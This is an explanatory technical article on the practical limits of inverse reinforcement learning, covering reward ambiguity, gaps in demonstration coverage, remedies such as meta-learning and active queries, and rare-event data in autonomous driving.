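# Practical limits of inverse reinforcement learning: missing situations, expert knowledge and environments that are hard to copy

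## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer someone's goals from a record of their actions. These methods produce a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, which a machine can then train itself to score highly on. They suit tasks that people perform easily but struggle to capture in a reward function written by hand. Driving is the usual example, but Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial reward function.

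### The parts of the problem

A commuter's drive home from work can illustrate the basic terms. The *state* is a full description of her situation at one moment, as the learner represents it, such as the road segment she is on and the weather. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as turning left. The *transition law* gives the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A left turn almost certainly leads to the next street when the road is dry, but on ice it sometimes leads to a ditch. The *reward* scores states or actions, usually based on *features*, measured properties such as minutes spent or kilometres of ice. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The states, actions, transition law and starting conditions together make up the *environment*, which can be real or simulated. Most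 models add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and finds a policy that earns as much of it as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as swapping the input and the output. The input is a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions taken in them. The *expert* is whoever gives the demonstrations, whether or not they act perfectly. The output is a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.

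The idea came from control engineering. A timeline in lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credits Rudolf Kalman with posing the inverse problem in 1964 and solving it for systems with a single control input. The problem is to take a rule for controlling a system and find the measures of performance for which that rule is the best one. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, applied the question to learning agents but offered no algorithm. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) published the first three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two need the expert's entire policy, while the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is what a researcher normally has.

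### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

The form of IRL that most later work builds on comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that the expert favours better-rewarded behaviour without always choosing the best. If ζ is a trajectory (one complete drive home, for instance), its probability is

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z, where R(ζ) = θ₁f₁(ζ) + θ₂f₂(ζ) + …

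Each f is the total of one feature along the trajectory, each θ is the weight on that feature, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, so the probabilities add up to one. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely, and a route that is better by one unit is about 2.7 times as likely. The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over routes would reproduce the expert's average feature totals, and this one adds no preference beyond what those totals require. Because every possible trajectory gets some probability, a wrong turn counts as a random slip and does not contradict the model.

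Learning then means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood, and its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is remarkably simple:

L(θ) = Σ log P(ζ | θ), summed over the demonstrations

∇L(θ) = (the expert's feature counts) − (the feature counts expected under the current policy)

If the expert meets less ice than the current policy does, the weight on ice goes down. When the two sets of counts agree, the gradient is zero and learning stops. The procedure alternates between two loops:

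1. Start from a guess at the weights, which can be all zeros.
2. *Inner loop*: find a good policy for the current reward. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s′)]. The value of a state is a softened maximum over its actions, V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a). The policy takes each action with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
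3. Run that policy forwards through the environment and add up the features it meets.
4. *Outer loop*: subtract those counts from the expert's, move the weights a small step in the direction of the difference, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the commuter has two ways home on winter evenings. The short one takes 20 minutes and crosses 2 km of ice, and the long one takes 25 minutes and crosses none. Over ten evenings she takes the long one nine times, so her averages are 24.5 minutes and 0.2 km of ice. With all weights at zero, the model splits evenly between the routes, which gives averages of 22.5 minutes and 1 km. The gradient is therefore +2.0 for minutes and −0.8 for ice. Repeated gradient steps converge to weights of roughly +0.38 per minute and −0.15 per kilometre of ice. These weights reproduce her nine-to-one preference exactly, but the positive weight on minutes implies that she likes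 longer drives.

Ziebart and colleagues used far richer data, GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 states and 22 features, such as road type, speed and kind of turn. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route. The improvement over the best rival IRL method was statistically significant but only about one percentage point.

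The exponential formula is exact only when each action has a fixed result, as on a road map, where a turn always leads to the same road. In a counterexample from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a sure path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. If the transition probabilities are just multiplied into the formula, it treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a small fixed penalty, so the model may predict the shortcut. The backward calculation in step 2 avoids this by averaging over outcomes that the agent cannot choose. This corrected form is called maximum *causal* entropy IRL.

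### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The arithmetic behind the commuter's odd result is correct, but her choices fix only the difference in reward between the two routes, and many pairs of weights produce that difference. Weights of zero per minute and −1.1 per kilometre of ice fit her ten evenings of choices just as well. So do weights of −0.2 per minute and −1.6 per kilometre, which are probably closer to what she cares about.

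Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Its extreme case is a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. This reward therefore always fits if the learner assumes that the expert is perfectly optimal. It does not fit under the maximum-entropy model, because it would mean that the commuter uses her routes equally often, and she does not. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives.

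A subtler ambiguity survives even the maximum-entropy model. Pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is *potential shaping*. If Φ is minus the distance from home and there is no discounting, the commuter earns an extra point for every kilometre closer to home and loses one for every kilometre farther away. Over a whole trip, these points add up to the difference in distance from home between start and finish. That difference is the same for every route, so the routes keep their ranking and their probabilities. For a perfectly optimal expert, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged under every transition law, a classical result that Gleave and Toyer credit to Ng and colleagues. Gleave and Toyer prove the same for the noisy expert of the maximum-entropy model. Multiplying the reward by a positive number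 also keeps the best policy, but it changes the noisy one. For example, doubling the commuter's weights turns odds of nine to one into 81 to one.

Differences due to shaping are harmless for anyone who only wants good behaviour, but differences in the trade-off between minutes and ice matter because they change the best route as soon as the roads change. Researchers therefore need a measure of error that ignores the harmless differences and catches the others. Arora and Doshi explain that comparing the learned and true rewards number by number does not work, and neither does counting the states in which two policies disagree, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They recommend comparing how much reward each policy receives under the expert's true reward function. The *suboptimality* is the amount of this reward lost by using a policy trained on the learned reward.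 Computing it requires the true reward, so it is mostly useful in test cases where the researcher wrote the reward.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that matches the expert's feature counts must earn the same total reward, whatever the weights are. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the counts match.

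### What IRL promised over copying

A simpler way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, without a reward. It needs no inner loop and works well in some settings. Its best-known weakness is that errors build on each other. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game from a person's driving. When it eventually steers slightly wrong, the car drifts towards the edge of the road and the screen shows a view that is rare in the training data, which makes another error more likely. If the program errs with probability ε on familiar views, the number of mistakes in T decisions can grow as T²ε, rather than the Tε expected if errors did not build on each other. With a 1% error rate and 100 decisions, nearly every decision could be wrong instead of about one. The program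 failed three or four times a lap, and more data of the same kind did not fix this.

However, compounding errors alone do not justify using IRL. Bagnell reports that a method called DAgger brought the failures close to zero without inferring any reward. The learned policy drives, the teacher supplies the correct steering angle at each moment, and the program retrains on everything collected so far. The drawback is that the teacher has to remain available.

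IRL also promised a goal that carries over to new situations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe copying as concerned with how an expert solves a task and IRL with why the expert behaves that way. If the council closes the street where a commuter turns left at the church, her habit is useless, but a planner can still use her dislike of delay and ice to work out a new route. Using a reward learned in one environment to train a policy in another is called *transfer*. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, count transfer as the main advantage of IRL, along with the fact that a reward describes a task compactly.

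The evidence that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works better than direct copying is mixed. In a 2013 comparison, Piot, Geist and Pietquin found that direct copying did better when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, and that estimating a reward first tended to add error in those cases. IRL did clearly better when the reward was simple or the transition law changed. Later work by the same group found that IRL could also do better with complicated rewards, given a good representation of the reward and the transitions. IRL's advantage also depends on the learner picking a suitable reward from the many that fit. An unsuitable one, such as the weights of +0.38 per minute and −0.15 per kilometre, would send the commuter's car the long way home all summer.

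### Three inputs and their limits

As Adams and colleagues summarise it, Russell's original statement of the problem listed three things a learner needs: the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information reaching the agent, and a model of the environment. In practice these become demonstrations, knowledge to interpret them, and an environment for the inner loop, each of which is often in short supply.

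Demonstrations are hard to get in "varying circumstances". *Coverage*, the share of relevant states and actions that the demonstrations inform the learner about, is rarely complete. Arora and Doshi note that recorded trajectories typically cover only part of the state space. Machines that work outside a factory will encounter states beyond that part. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, observe that self-driving cars, drones and similar robots inevitably meet novel situations that nobody can list in advance. Some of these situations are too dangerous for an expert to demonstrate, and demonstrating the rest takes expert time, which costs money.

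Before any learning starts, someone has to use knowledge of the task to choose the features, decide what the expert could see, and assume something about how the expert makes mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues gave their model 22 properties of roads. If a driver avoids a street because of its potholes, and potholes are not among the listed properties, the model has to attribute the avoidance to one that is, such as the number of lanes. People who know the task are best placed to notice the missing property, but they seldom run the algorithm.

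The environment is the easiest requirement to overlook, because the name "inverse reinforcement learning" doesn't suggest it. Bagnell prefers the older term "inverse optimal control" because the system is usually unknown in reinforcement learning, whereas the inverse methods typically take it as given. Step 2 above uses the transition law directly, and must be repeated after every change to the weights. Ziebart and colleagues had a complete road map, but still restricted their model to a smaller set of reasonably good routes to save time. Where no such map exists, the learner can train a policy by trial and error, but Gleave and Toyer describe a full training run for each new guess at the reward as extremely resource-intensive. Faster methods use only a few training steps per guess, but those steps still require either a simulator or driving on real roads with other people on them.

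## What a learned reward says about situations nobody demonstrated

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the gradient for each feature's reward weight is the expert's feature count minus the count expected under the current policy. If the demonstration environment doesn't contain a feature, both counts are zero under any policy, so the weight stays at its initial value. If the feature was present but the expert avoided it, the weight goes down.

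### Ice on the short cut

Take a driver with two ways to work. The main road takes 10 minutes. The short cut takes 8, but in winter it is icy, and on winter mornings she takes the main road nine times in ten. Her choices cannot settle the price of a minute and the price of ice together, so let each minute cost 1 and let the ice cost c. The main road then has a reward of −10 and the short cut −8 − c. In the maximum-entropy model, the odds between them are the exponential of the difference:

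P(main road) / P(short cut) = exp(−10 + 8 + c) = exp(c − 2) = 9

so c = 2 + ln 9, or about 4.2. The ice is as bad for her as 4.2 extra minutes of driving.

Gradient steps reach the same answer. With the weight on ice at zero, the two roads differ only by two minutes, and the model predicts that she takes the short cut on 88% of mornings, when she actually takes it on 10%. The ice component of the gradient is 0.10 − 0.88 = −0.78, so the weight falls until the prediction is also 10%, which happens at −4.2.

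Now suppose all the recordings date from July. Neither road has ice, and she takes the quicker one 88% of the time. Her ice count and every policy's ice count are zero, so training never changes the ice weight. An ice cost of 0, 4.2 or 1,000 explains the July drives equally well. If the weight starts at zero, it stays there, and in January a planner using the learned reward sends the car over the ice every morning. By the driver's own standard, each trip has a cost of 12.2 instead of 10, a suboptimality of 2.2 that no check against the July data would reveal. Random starting weights would only make the ice cost random, and a penalty on large weights, a common guard against overfitting, would pull it back to zero.

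### Rewards that single out the demonstrated path

A neural network reward computes a score from a description of the state and has no separate weight for ice. Training raises the scores of states that the expert visits more often than the current policy does, and lowers the scores of states that the policy visits more often. With few demonstrations, good states can score badly because nobody recorded the expert there, which is the opposite of the mistake on the icy road.

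*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows on a simple task how a learned reward can fail to generalise beyond the demonstrations. A point moves around a plane and has to reach a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations each start from a different corner and last five steps. A useful reward would rise towards the goal from every direction. The researchers tested AIRL (adversarial IRL), a widely used maximum-entropy method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the learner's. The reward it learned was X-shaped, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low everywhere else.

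Their own method, BC-IRL, keeps the two loops but changes the aim of the outer one:

1. Let the current policy explore, and improve it by one step of reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. Compare the improved policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. The loss is the average squared difference.
3. Work out how that loss would have changed under a slightly different reward, by differentiating through the update in step 1, and adjust the reward accordingly.

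A learned reward matters for the policy it produces. When the policy explores, it leaves the demonstrated paths, and a reward that is flat away from those paths produces poor updates. On the point task, BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a smooth bowl centred close to the goal.

To test the rewards, the researchers froze them and used them to train new policies from scratch for 5 million steps, from starting points that did not overlap with the original ones. The squared distance from the goal at the end of a run was 0.04 for BC-IRL and 0.53 for AIRL. It was 0.36 for maximum-entropy IRL with an exact sum over trajectories, which suggests that the problem lies in the objective itself and not only in the approximations that larger tasks require.

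Those last two averages are uncertain, though, because each comes from three runs and the reported spreads, 0.78 for AIRL and 0.62 for the exact method, are larger than the averages. Since the measure cannot go below zero, this looks like one failed run and two good ones for each method. Another maximum-entropy method, f-IRL, gives firmer evidence. Policies trained on its reward finished at 0.08 when they started from the original points and at 1.04, with a spread of 0.15, when they started from the new ones.

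Longer training largely fixed AIRL's policy, which finished at 0.08 after 15 million steps, three times the original number. All four demonstrations end at the goal, where the arms of the X meet, so AIRL's learned reward peaked close to it. The reward gave almost no guidance on the way there, and the policy had to wander for a long time before it found the peak. One effect of poor coverage is therefore extra training time, which is a bigger problem on a real machine than in a fast simulator.

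BC-IRL's advantage also depends on the task. Szot and colleagues tested a task with an obstacle in front of the goal and supplied 100 demonstrations. From new starting points, BC-IRL finished at 0.79, close to exact maximum entropy at 0.83, while AIRL finished at 1.42. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal trained better policies than BC-IRL's learned reward.

The larger experiment used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a target in 20 steps. The 100 demonstrations had targets inside a cube with 20 cm sides. For targets in that cube, policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 96% of the time, and those trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 100% of the time. The researchers then drew targets from larger cubes and trained new policies there on the frozen rewards. For comparison, they also ran a behavioural cloning policy without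 retraining it.

| Side of the cube of targets | New policy trained on BC-IRL's reward | New policy trained on AIRL's reward | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% |

The results for the 40 cm cube are encouraging for IRL in general, because even AIRL's reward carried over well to targets where copying failed almost half the time. On the 55 cm cube, only about 5% of which lies inside the original cube, AIRL's reward did no better than copying. BC-IRL's 76% is clearly better, although it comes from three runs with a spread of 16 points.

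### More demonstrations of the same situations

Szot and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. For targets in the largest cube, AIRL's reward gave 42% success with 5 demonstrations, 48% with 25, 40% with 50 and 38% with 100 (34% in the main experiment). Increasing the number from 5 to 100 therefore brought no improvement there, but it raised success from 84% to 93% in the 40 cm cube, where targets were closer to the region the expert demonstrated.

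A thousand July drives give a more precise estimate of how much a minute matters than ten drives do, but the ice component of the gradient is still zero minus zero. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhou and Li (2024), notes that the ambiguity persists even with infinite data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. How far feedback can narrow down the reward depends more on how the available options differ in their features than on the amount of feedback. Feedback on two roads that differ only in travel time, for example, can show a learner only how much time matters.

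More varied recordings can fill the gaps in an expert's demonstrations, even if their quality is somewhat lower. *CLARE* (2023) uses the term "reward extrapolation error" for the failure of a learned reward in unfamiliar surroundings, and addresses it by adding lower-quality but more diverse recordings to the expert's. For example, if the expert was recorded only in summer, a mediocre driver's winter recordings can be more useful than more summer recordings of the expert.

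The demonstrations have to vary in the same way as the new situations will. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) learned a reward from experts who pursued different targets within one task. That reward worked for new targets in the same task, but performance dropped on new tasks.

### Better starting weights from other tasks

If an untouched weight keeps its starting value, one remedy is to choose a better starting value. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find one by practising on related tasks. For each practice task they start from shared weights θ and take a gradient step on a few demonstrations:

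φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is the maximum-entropy loss (the negative of the log-likelihood) and α is the step size. The method then measures how well the adjusted weights φ explain other demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ to improve this score across all the practice tasks. In the driver example, practice on towns with icy winters would give ice a negative starting weight, and a summer of recordings in a new town would leave that weight unchanged.

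The harder test took place in simulated houses, where an agent had to walk to an object or fetch it and carry it elsewhere. After training on 1,004 practice tasks, the method received five demonstrations of each new task. It succeeded on 77.3% of the new tasks, compared with 65.4% for IRL from scratch and 4.3% for behavioural cloning.

The 77.3% total doesn't seem to match its parts, 52.3% on fetching and 90.7% on walking. The other methods' totals imply an even mix of the two, which would give about 72%, so the real gain is probably closer to six points than twelve. On a simpler navigation game, learning from scratch caught up once it had about 20 demonstrations.

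Practice does not always help. When the researchers trained one reward on all the practice tasks together and then adapted it, success fell to 60.8%, lower than when learning from scratch. Their method also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the practice tasks. Practice in towns without ice would leave the weight on ice unchanged.

A further objection concerns the environments. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that methods of this kind usually have to interact with an environment for every practice task. A company may own recordings of cleaning robots in hundreds of homes without being able to recreate the homes. Their own method uses only recordings from the related tasks, a few demonstrations of the new task, and trial and error in the new task's environment. Its reward has two parts:

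R = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The first part, d, is a classifier's estimate of how well an action in a given state fits expert behaviour on this task. Liu and Zhang train the classifier on all the recordings. The second part, weighted by λ, uses p, an estimate of the number of steps from a state to the nearest expert state. It rewards the agent for every step back towards an expert state, guidance that the X-shaped reward lacked. If p is fixed and there is no discounting, this part is also potential shaping (with Φ = −λp), so it should speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

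In mazes, block stacking and robot manipulation, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points above the best competing method for each task. In *ConTraIRL* (2026), policies tested on pairings of goals and transition laws that were absent from training earned 93–97% of the expert's return, compared with 88–92% for two of the competing methods and 50–57% for the third.

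These are the strongest recent results for borrowing from other tasks. However, Liu and Zhang varied the positions of objects, the layouts of tables and the starting poses of robots. Coping with a rearranged table does not show that a robot could cope with a hazard missing from all of its recordings.

### Averages and worst cases over the rewards that fit

A learner without related tasks can at least take the ambiguity into account. Most IRL methods find one reward that fits the demonstrations and plan with it, which works if that reward happens to be close to the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, instead look for the policy that loses least on average over a bounded set of the rewards that fit. A policy's expected total is linear in the reward, so they can average the rewards first and then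 plan once. For a perfectly optimal expert, the average turns out to be very simple:

- In a state that the expert visited, the expert's action scores 1 and every other action scores 0.
- In a state missing from the data, their algorithm gives every action the same score, 1 divided by the number of actions.

A planner with this reward comes very close to copying the expert. It repeats the expert's actions wherever it can, and elsewhere it prefers only actions that lead back to states where it can score 1 again. In simulations on 10-by-10 grids, the researchers reversed the direction in which each arrow action moves the agent. The resulting policy still resembled one built to repeat the expert's actions as closely as possible. The simulations did not measure how much of the expert's true reward this behaviour loses. Averaging avoids an arbitrary guess about the unvisited states, but it also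 loses much of the goal that IRL was meant to recover.

The cautious alternative is to prepare for the worst case among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. To train a policy this way, Zhou and Li repeatedly search a set of rewards that explain the demonstrations nearly as well as the best one, find the reward under which the current policy falls furthest short, and train the policy to do better on it. In their 2024 experiments, this beat standard imitation methods on tasks with few demonstrations and in changed environments.

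*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025; ICLR 2026) adds a measure of how bad the worst case is. In its example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three objects on a three-lane road. The learner has to estimate how much she would prefer a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but the rewards that fit the learner's one demonstration and five comparisons give answers from −0.62 to 1.02.

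The method reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed maximum error of 0.82. That is half the worst-case error of a learner that picked an arbitrary fitting reward, which could be wrong by as much as 1.64. But the range of possible values includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers. Knowing this may be more useful to the designer than the estimate itself, because it shows that more feedback is needed before relying on the answer. The algorithm only compares two given policies, and other uses, such as training a policy, are left to future work.

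Both approaches need limits on how large a reward can be, and in the icy road example those limits determine which road the planner takes. Suppose the designer assumes that the penalty for driving on ice is between 0 and 10. The main road is then at most 2 worse than the short cut, if the penalty is 0, while the short cut could be 8 worse than the main road, if the penalty is 10. A worst-case planner therefore takes the main road. So does an averaging planner that treats every penalty in the range as equally likely, because the average penalty of 5 outweighs the two minutes saved.

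If the designer also allows for drivers who enjoy ice, with ice costs from −10 to 10, both planners switch to the short cut. The average cost of ice is then zero, and the main road's worst loss is 12, compared with 8 for the short cut. The July drives fit either range equally well, so the choice of road depends on prior knowledge about ice.

Lazzati and Metelli recognise this difficulty in their work on averaging, and prove that giving equal weight to every reward value between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others in advance, though it looks neutral. Their own average corrects that bias but does not add the missing information that ice is dangerous.

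A person could supply that fact in a sentence. *Masked IRL* uses a large language model to combine demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. The demonstrations show how to do the task, and the instructions indicate which details of the state matter. Real instructions are often ambiguous too, so the method uses each source to help interpret the other.

### Asking the expert about chosen states

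The most direct remedy is to ask the expert about the missing situation. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. Before each new demonstration, it calculates which starting state would give the most information on average. For the driver, a good choice would be a January morning at the turn-off to the short cut. One demonstration would not be conclusive, since she takes the icy road one time in ten, but the method allows for such noise, much as maximum-entropy IRL does.

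Bajgar and colleagues distinguish learning the reward from learning whether the current policy makes serious mistakes. The latter can take fewer questions. Once the learner knows that the penalty for ice outweighs two minutes of travel, it can choose between these two roads. Asking whether the penalty is 4 or 40 would waste the driver's time, unless the learner will later face roads where the difference matters.

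The first test used a grid where the learner was given the goal but not the penalties for three kinds of obstacle (mud, water and lava). Both versions of the method found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. An earlier method from 2023 learned nothing useful because it selected states where the expert's actions were hard to predict. It kept choosing a "jail" cell with no exit, where no action makes a difference and the expert acts at random.

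On larger grids with random rewards, the new methods' advantage over older ones was uneven. With two possible starting states, a version that gives more weight to states the policy frequently visits had no remaining loss by the 50th query. With starting states spread over the whole grid, the new methods did only about as well as a 2018 method.

The method comes with a proof that it will eventually reach a policy within ε of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The expected number of queries is at most

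4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, h is a cap on the initial uncertainty, and β measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. This is far too loose to plan a budget with. For 100 states, four actions, ε and δ of 0.1, β of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, it comes to about 1.5 trillion queries. In the experiment with two starting states, about 50 were enough to meet the same standard of ε and δ.

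Active queries are the best of these remedies for the icy road because they add new information about the driver's own preferences. They also require a lot from the designer, since Bajgar and colleagues assume that the learner knows everything about the environment except the reward, and that the expert can start from any state the learner picks. If the designer builds the list of states from July recordings, the list won't include an icy road, so the learner can't ask about one.

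When the existing environment lacks the right situation, the learner can sometimes choose a different environment and ask the expert for demonstrations there. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this approach needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. In either environment, someone has to be able to put the expert in the chosen situation, and some situations are too rare or too dangerous for that.

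## Rare, dangerous and superhuman tasks that cannot be demonstrated

Asking the expert for another demonstration only works if the expert can get into the situation and knows what to do there. Some events, such as a sofa falling off a lorry, are so rare that nobody meets them while recording, though more hours of recording help. Other situations are missing because competent experts avoid them. Good drivers rarely skid, so recording more of them will still produce very few skids. Some tasks, such as reacting within ten milliseconds, are beyond any person, so no good human demonstration exists.

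### How many recordings a rare event needs

If an event has probability p in each episode (one drive, say) and the episodes are independent, the chance of recording it at least once in n episodes is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event has probability p of happening on each drive, a 95% chance of recording it at least once requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) drives, which is close to 3/p when p is small. For an event that happens once in 10,000 drives, that is about 30,000 drives, or 60 years for a commuter who makes 500 trips a year. One example is also weak evidence of the driver's preferences, because maximum-entropy IRL allows for random mistakes and a single action could be one. A 95% chance of recording at least ten examples requires about 157,000 drives.

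The same formula applies to testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the report's benchmark for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Their estimates ran to hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on the type of harm and the precision required. Paddock told Automotive Fleet at the time that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

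Fleets have grown much larger since then. In February, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported a total of nearly 200 million miles, and by May it was providing over half a million trips a week. At that rate, an event that happens once in 10,000 trips occurs about 50 times a week, but one that happens once in a billion trips occurs only once every 38 years on average. Because a computer drove these miles, the data show what the current policy did in a rare situation, and someone still has to supply what an expert would have done.

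Finding the rare moments in the logs also takes a lot of work. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving for difficult situations such as debris on the road. Automatic rules and an AI model that reads images kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then threw out 70% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the original total. For part of the resulting dataset, experts scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10 at a critical moment. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, these scores cover actions that nobody took.

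Even a collection of rare events covers some hazards much better than others. *nuReasoning* (2026) contains 20,000 expert-checked clips, a large share of which show road works. A learner could train on thousands of road works scenes and still learn little about floods. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) adds experts' reasoning to recordings of rare scenes, which could help a learner infer why the driver acted as they did. However, as its title indicates, current driving models do not reliably act on the reasoning they produce.

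### An IRL planner on the Las Vegas Strip

The best test of IRL in real traffic comes from Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe their system, DriveIRL, as the first planner based on IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. It chooses a path in three steps:

1. A hand-written generator proposes 50 to 150 paths along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
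2. A hand-written safety filter imagines that the car follows a path for one second and then brakes firmly while the vehicle ahead brakes hard. It removes the path if the gap would fall below 1.5 metres.
3. A neural network gives each remaining path a reward, and the car follows the best one.

The method learns only the reward. It trains with the maximum-entropy formula, but computes the normalizing constant Z by summing over the proposed paths instead of all possible trajectories, so it doesn't need to train a new policy for every guess at the reward.

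The data came from a skilled driver in central Las Vegas and consisted of 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours. In 90% of the scenes the car went straight, and in 29% it never moved. The researchers mainly wanted the car to follow other traffic well, so they removed every scene in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. The data also lacked dangerous situations. By the researchers' measures, the human driver never hit or tailgated the vehicle ahead in the test scenes.

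This helps explain why the planner needs a hand-written filter. In replays of 3,000 test scenes, the collision rate was 0.3% with the learned reward alone and 0.1% with the filter added, compared with 0.5% for a standard car-following formula.

On the Strip, the car drove autonomously for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. The safety driver intervened twice because of undesirable behaviour, both times when the filter was off. The other takeovers were mandatory, because the system was not meant to handle construction zones, bus stops or emergency vehicles. A person therefore drove about a fifth of the distance, mostly in the kinds of situation this section covers. A separate video shows the planner mishandling a car that cut in sharply. The trial is good evidence that a planner with a learned reward can cope with heavy traffic, but 19.5 miles is too short a distance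 to learn much about how it handles rare events.

Phan-Minh and colleagues also tried to make better use of the unusual scenes in their data. Duplicating turns and close encounters in the training set did not help the main model, whose safety score fell from 0.925 to 0.913. A training loss that gives more weight to badly predicted scenes worked better. Neither technique can restore lane changes that are no longer in the data.

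### Perturbed and simulated hazards

The easiest way to create a missing state is to alter a recorded one slightly. During training, Phan-Minh and colleagues randomly shifted the car's starting position, typically by about a metre, and slightly changed its heading and speed, so the reward also had to rank paths that began where the expert had not been. Without these shifts, the tailgating rate rose from 1.5% to 5.5%. Larger shifts did not improve results further. The method relies on the expert's path still being sensible from a metre away, so it cannot reproduce hazards that look nothing like the recordings.

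A simulator can stage such hazards. *TaCarla* (2026), a dataset recorded in the driving simulator CARLA, has 353 accident scenes and 255 in which the car loses control, compared with 28 and 18 in an earlier dataset, Bench2Drive. But it has only 43 blocked intersections, compared with 582 in Bench2Drive. The designers of a simulated dataset decide how often each hazard appears, so the data will not include any hazard they did not think of.

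Generative models make it easier to extend the list of simulated situations. Waymo's engineers can describe a scene in words and get matching camera and laser-scanner data, even for things its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The company did not publish a measurement of how much safer this makes its cars.

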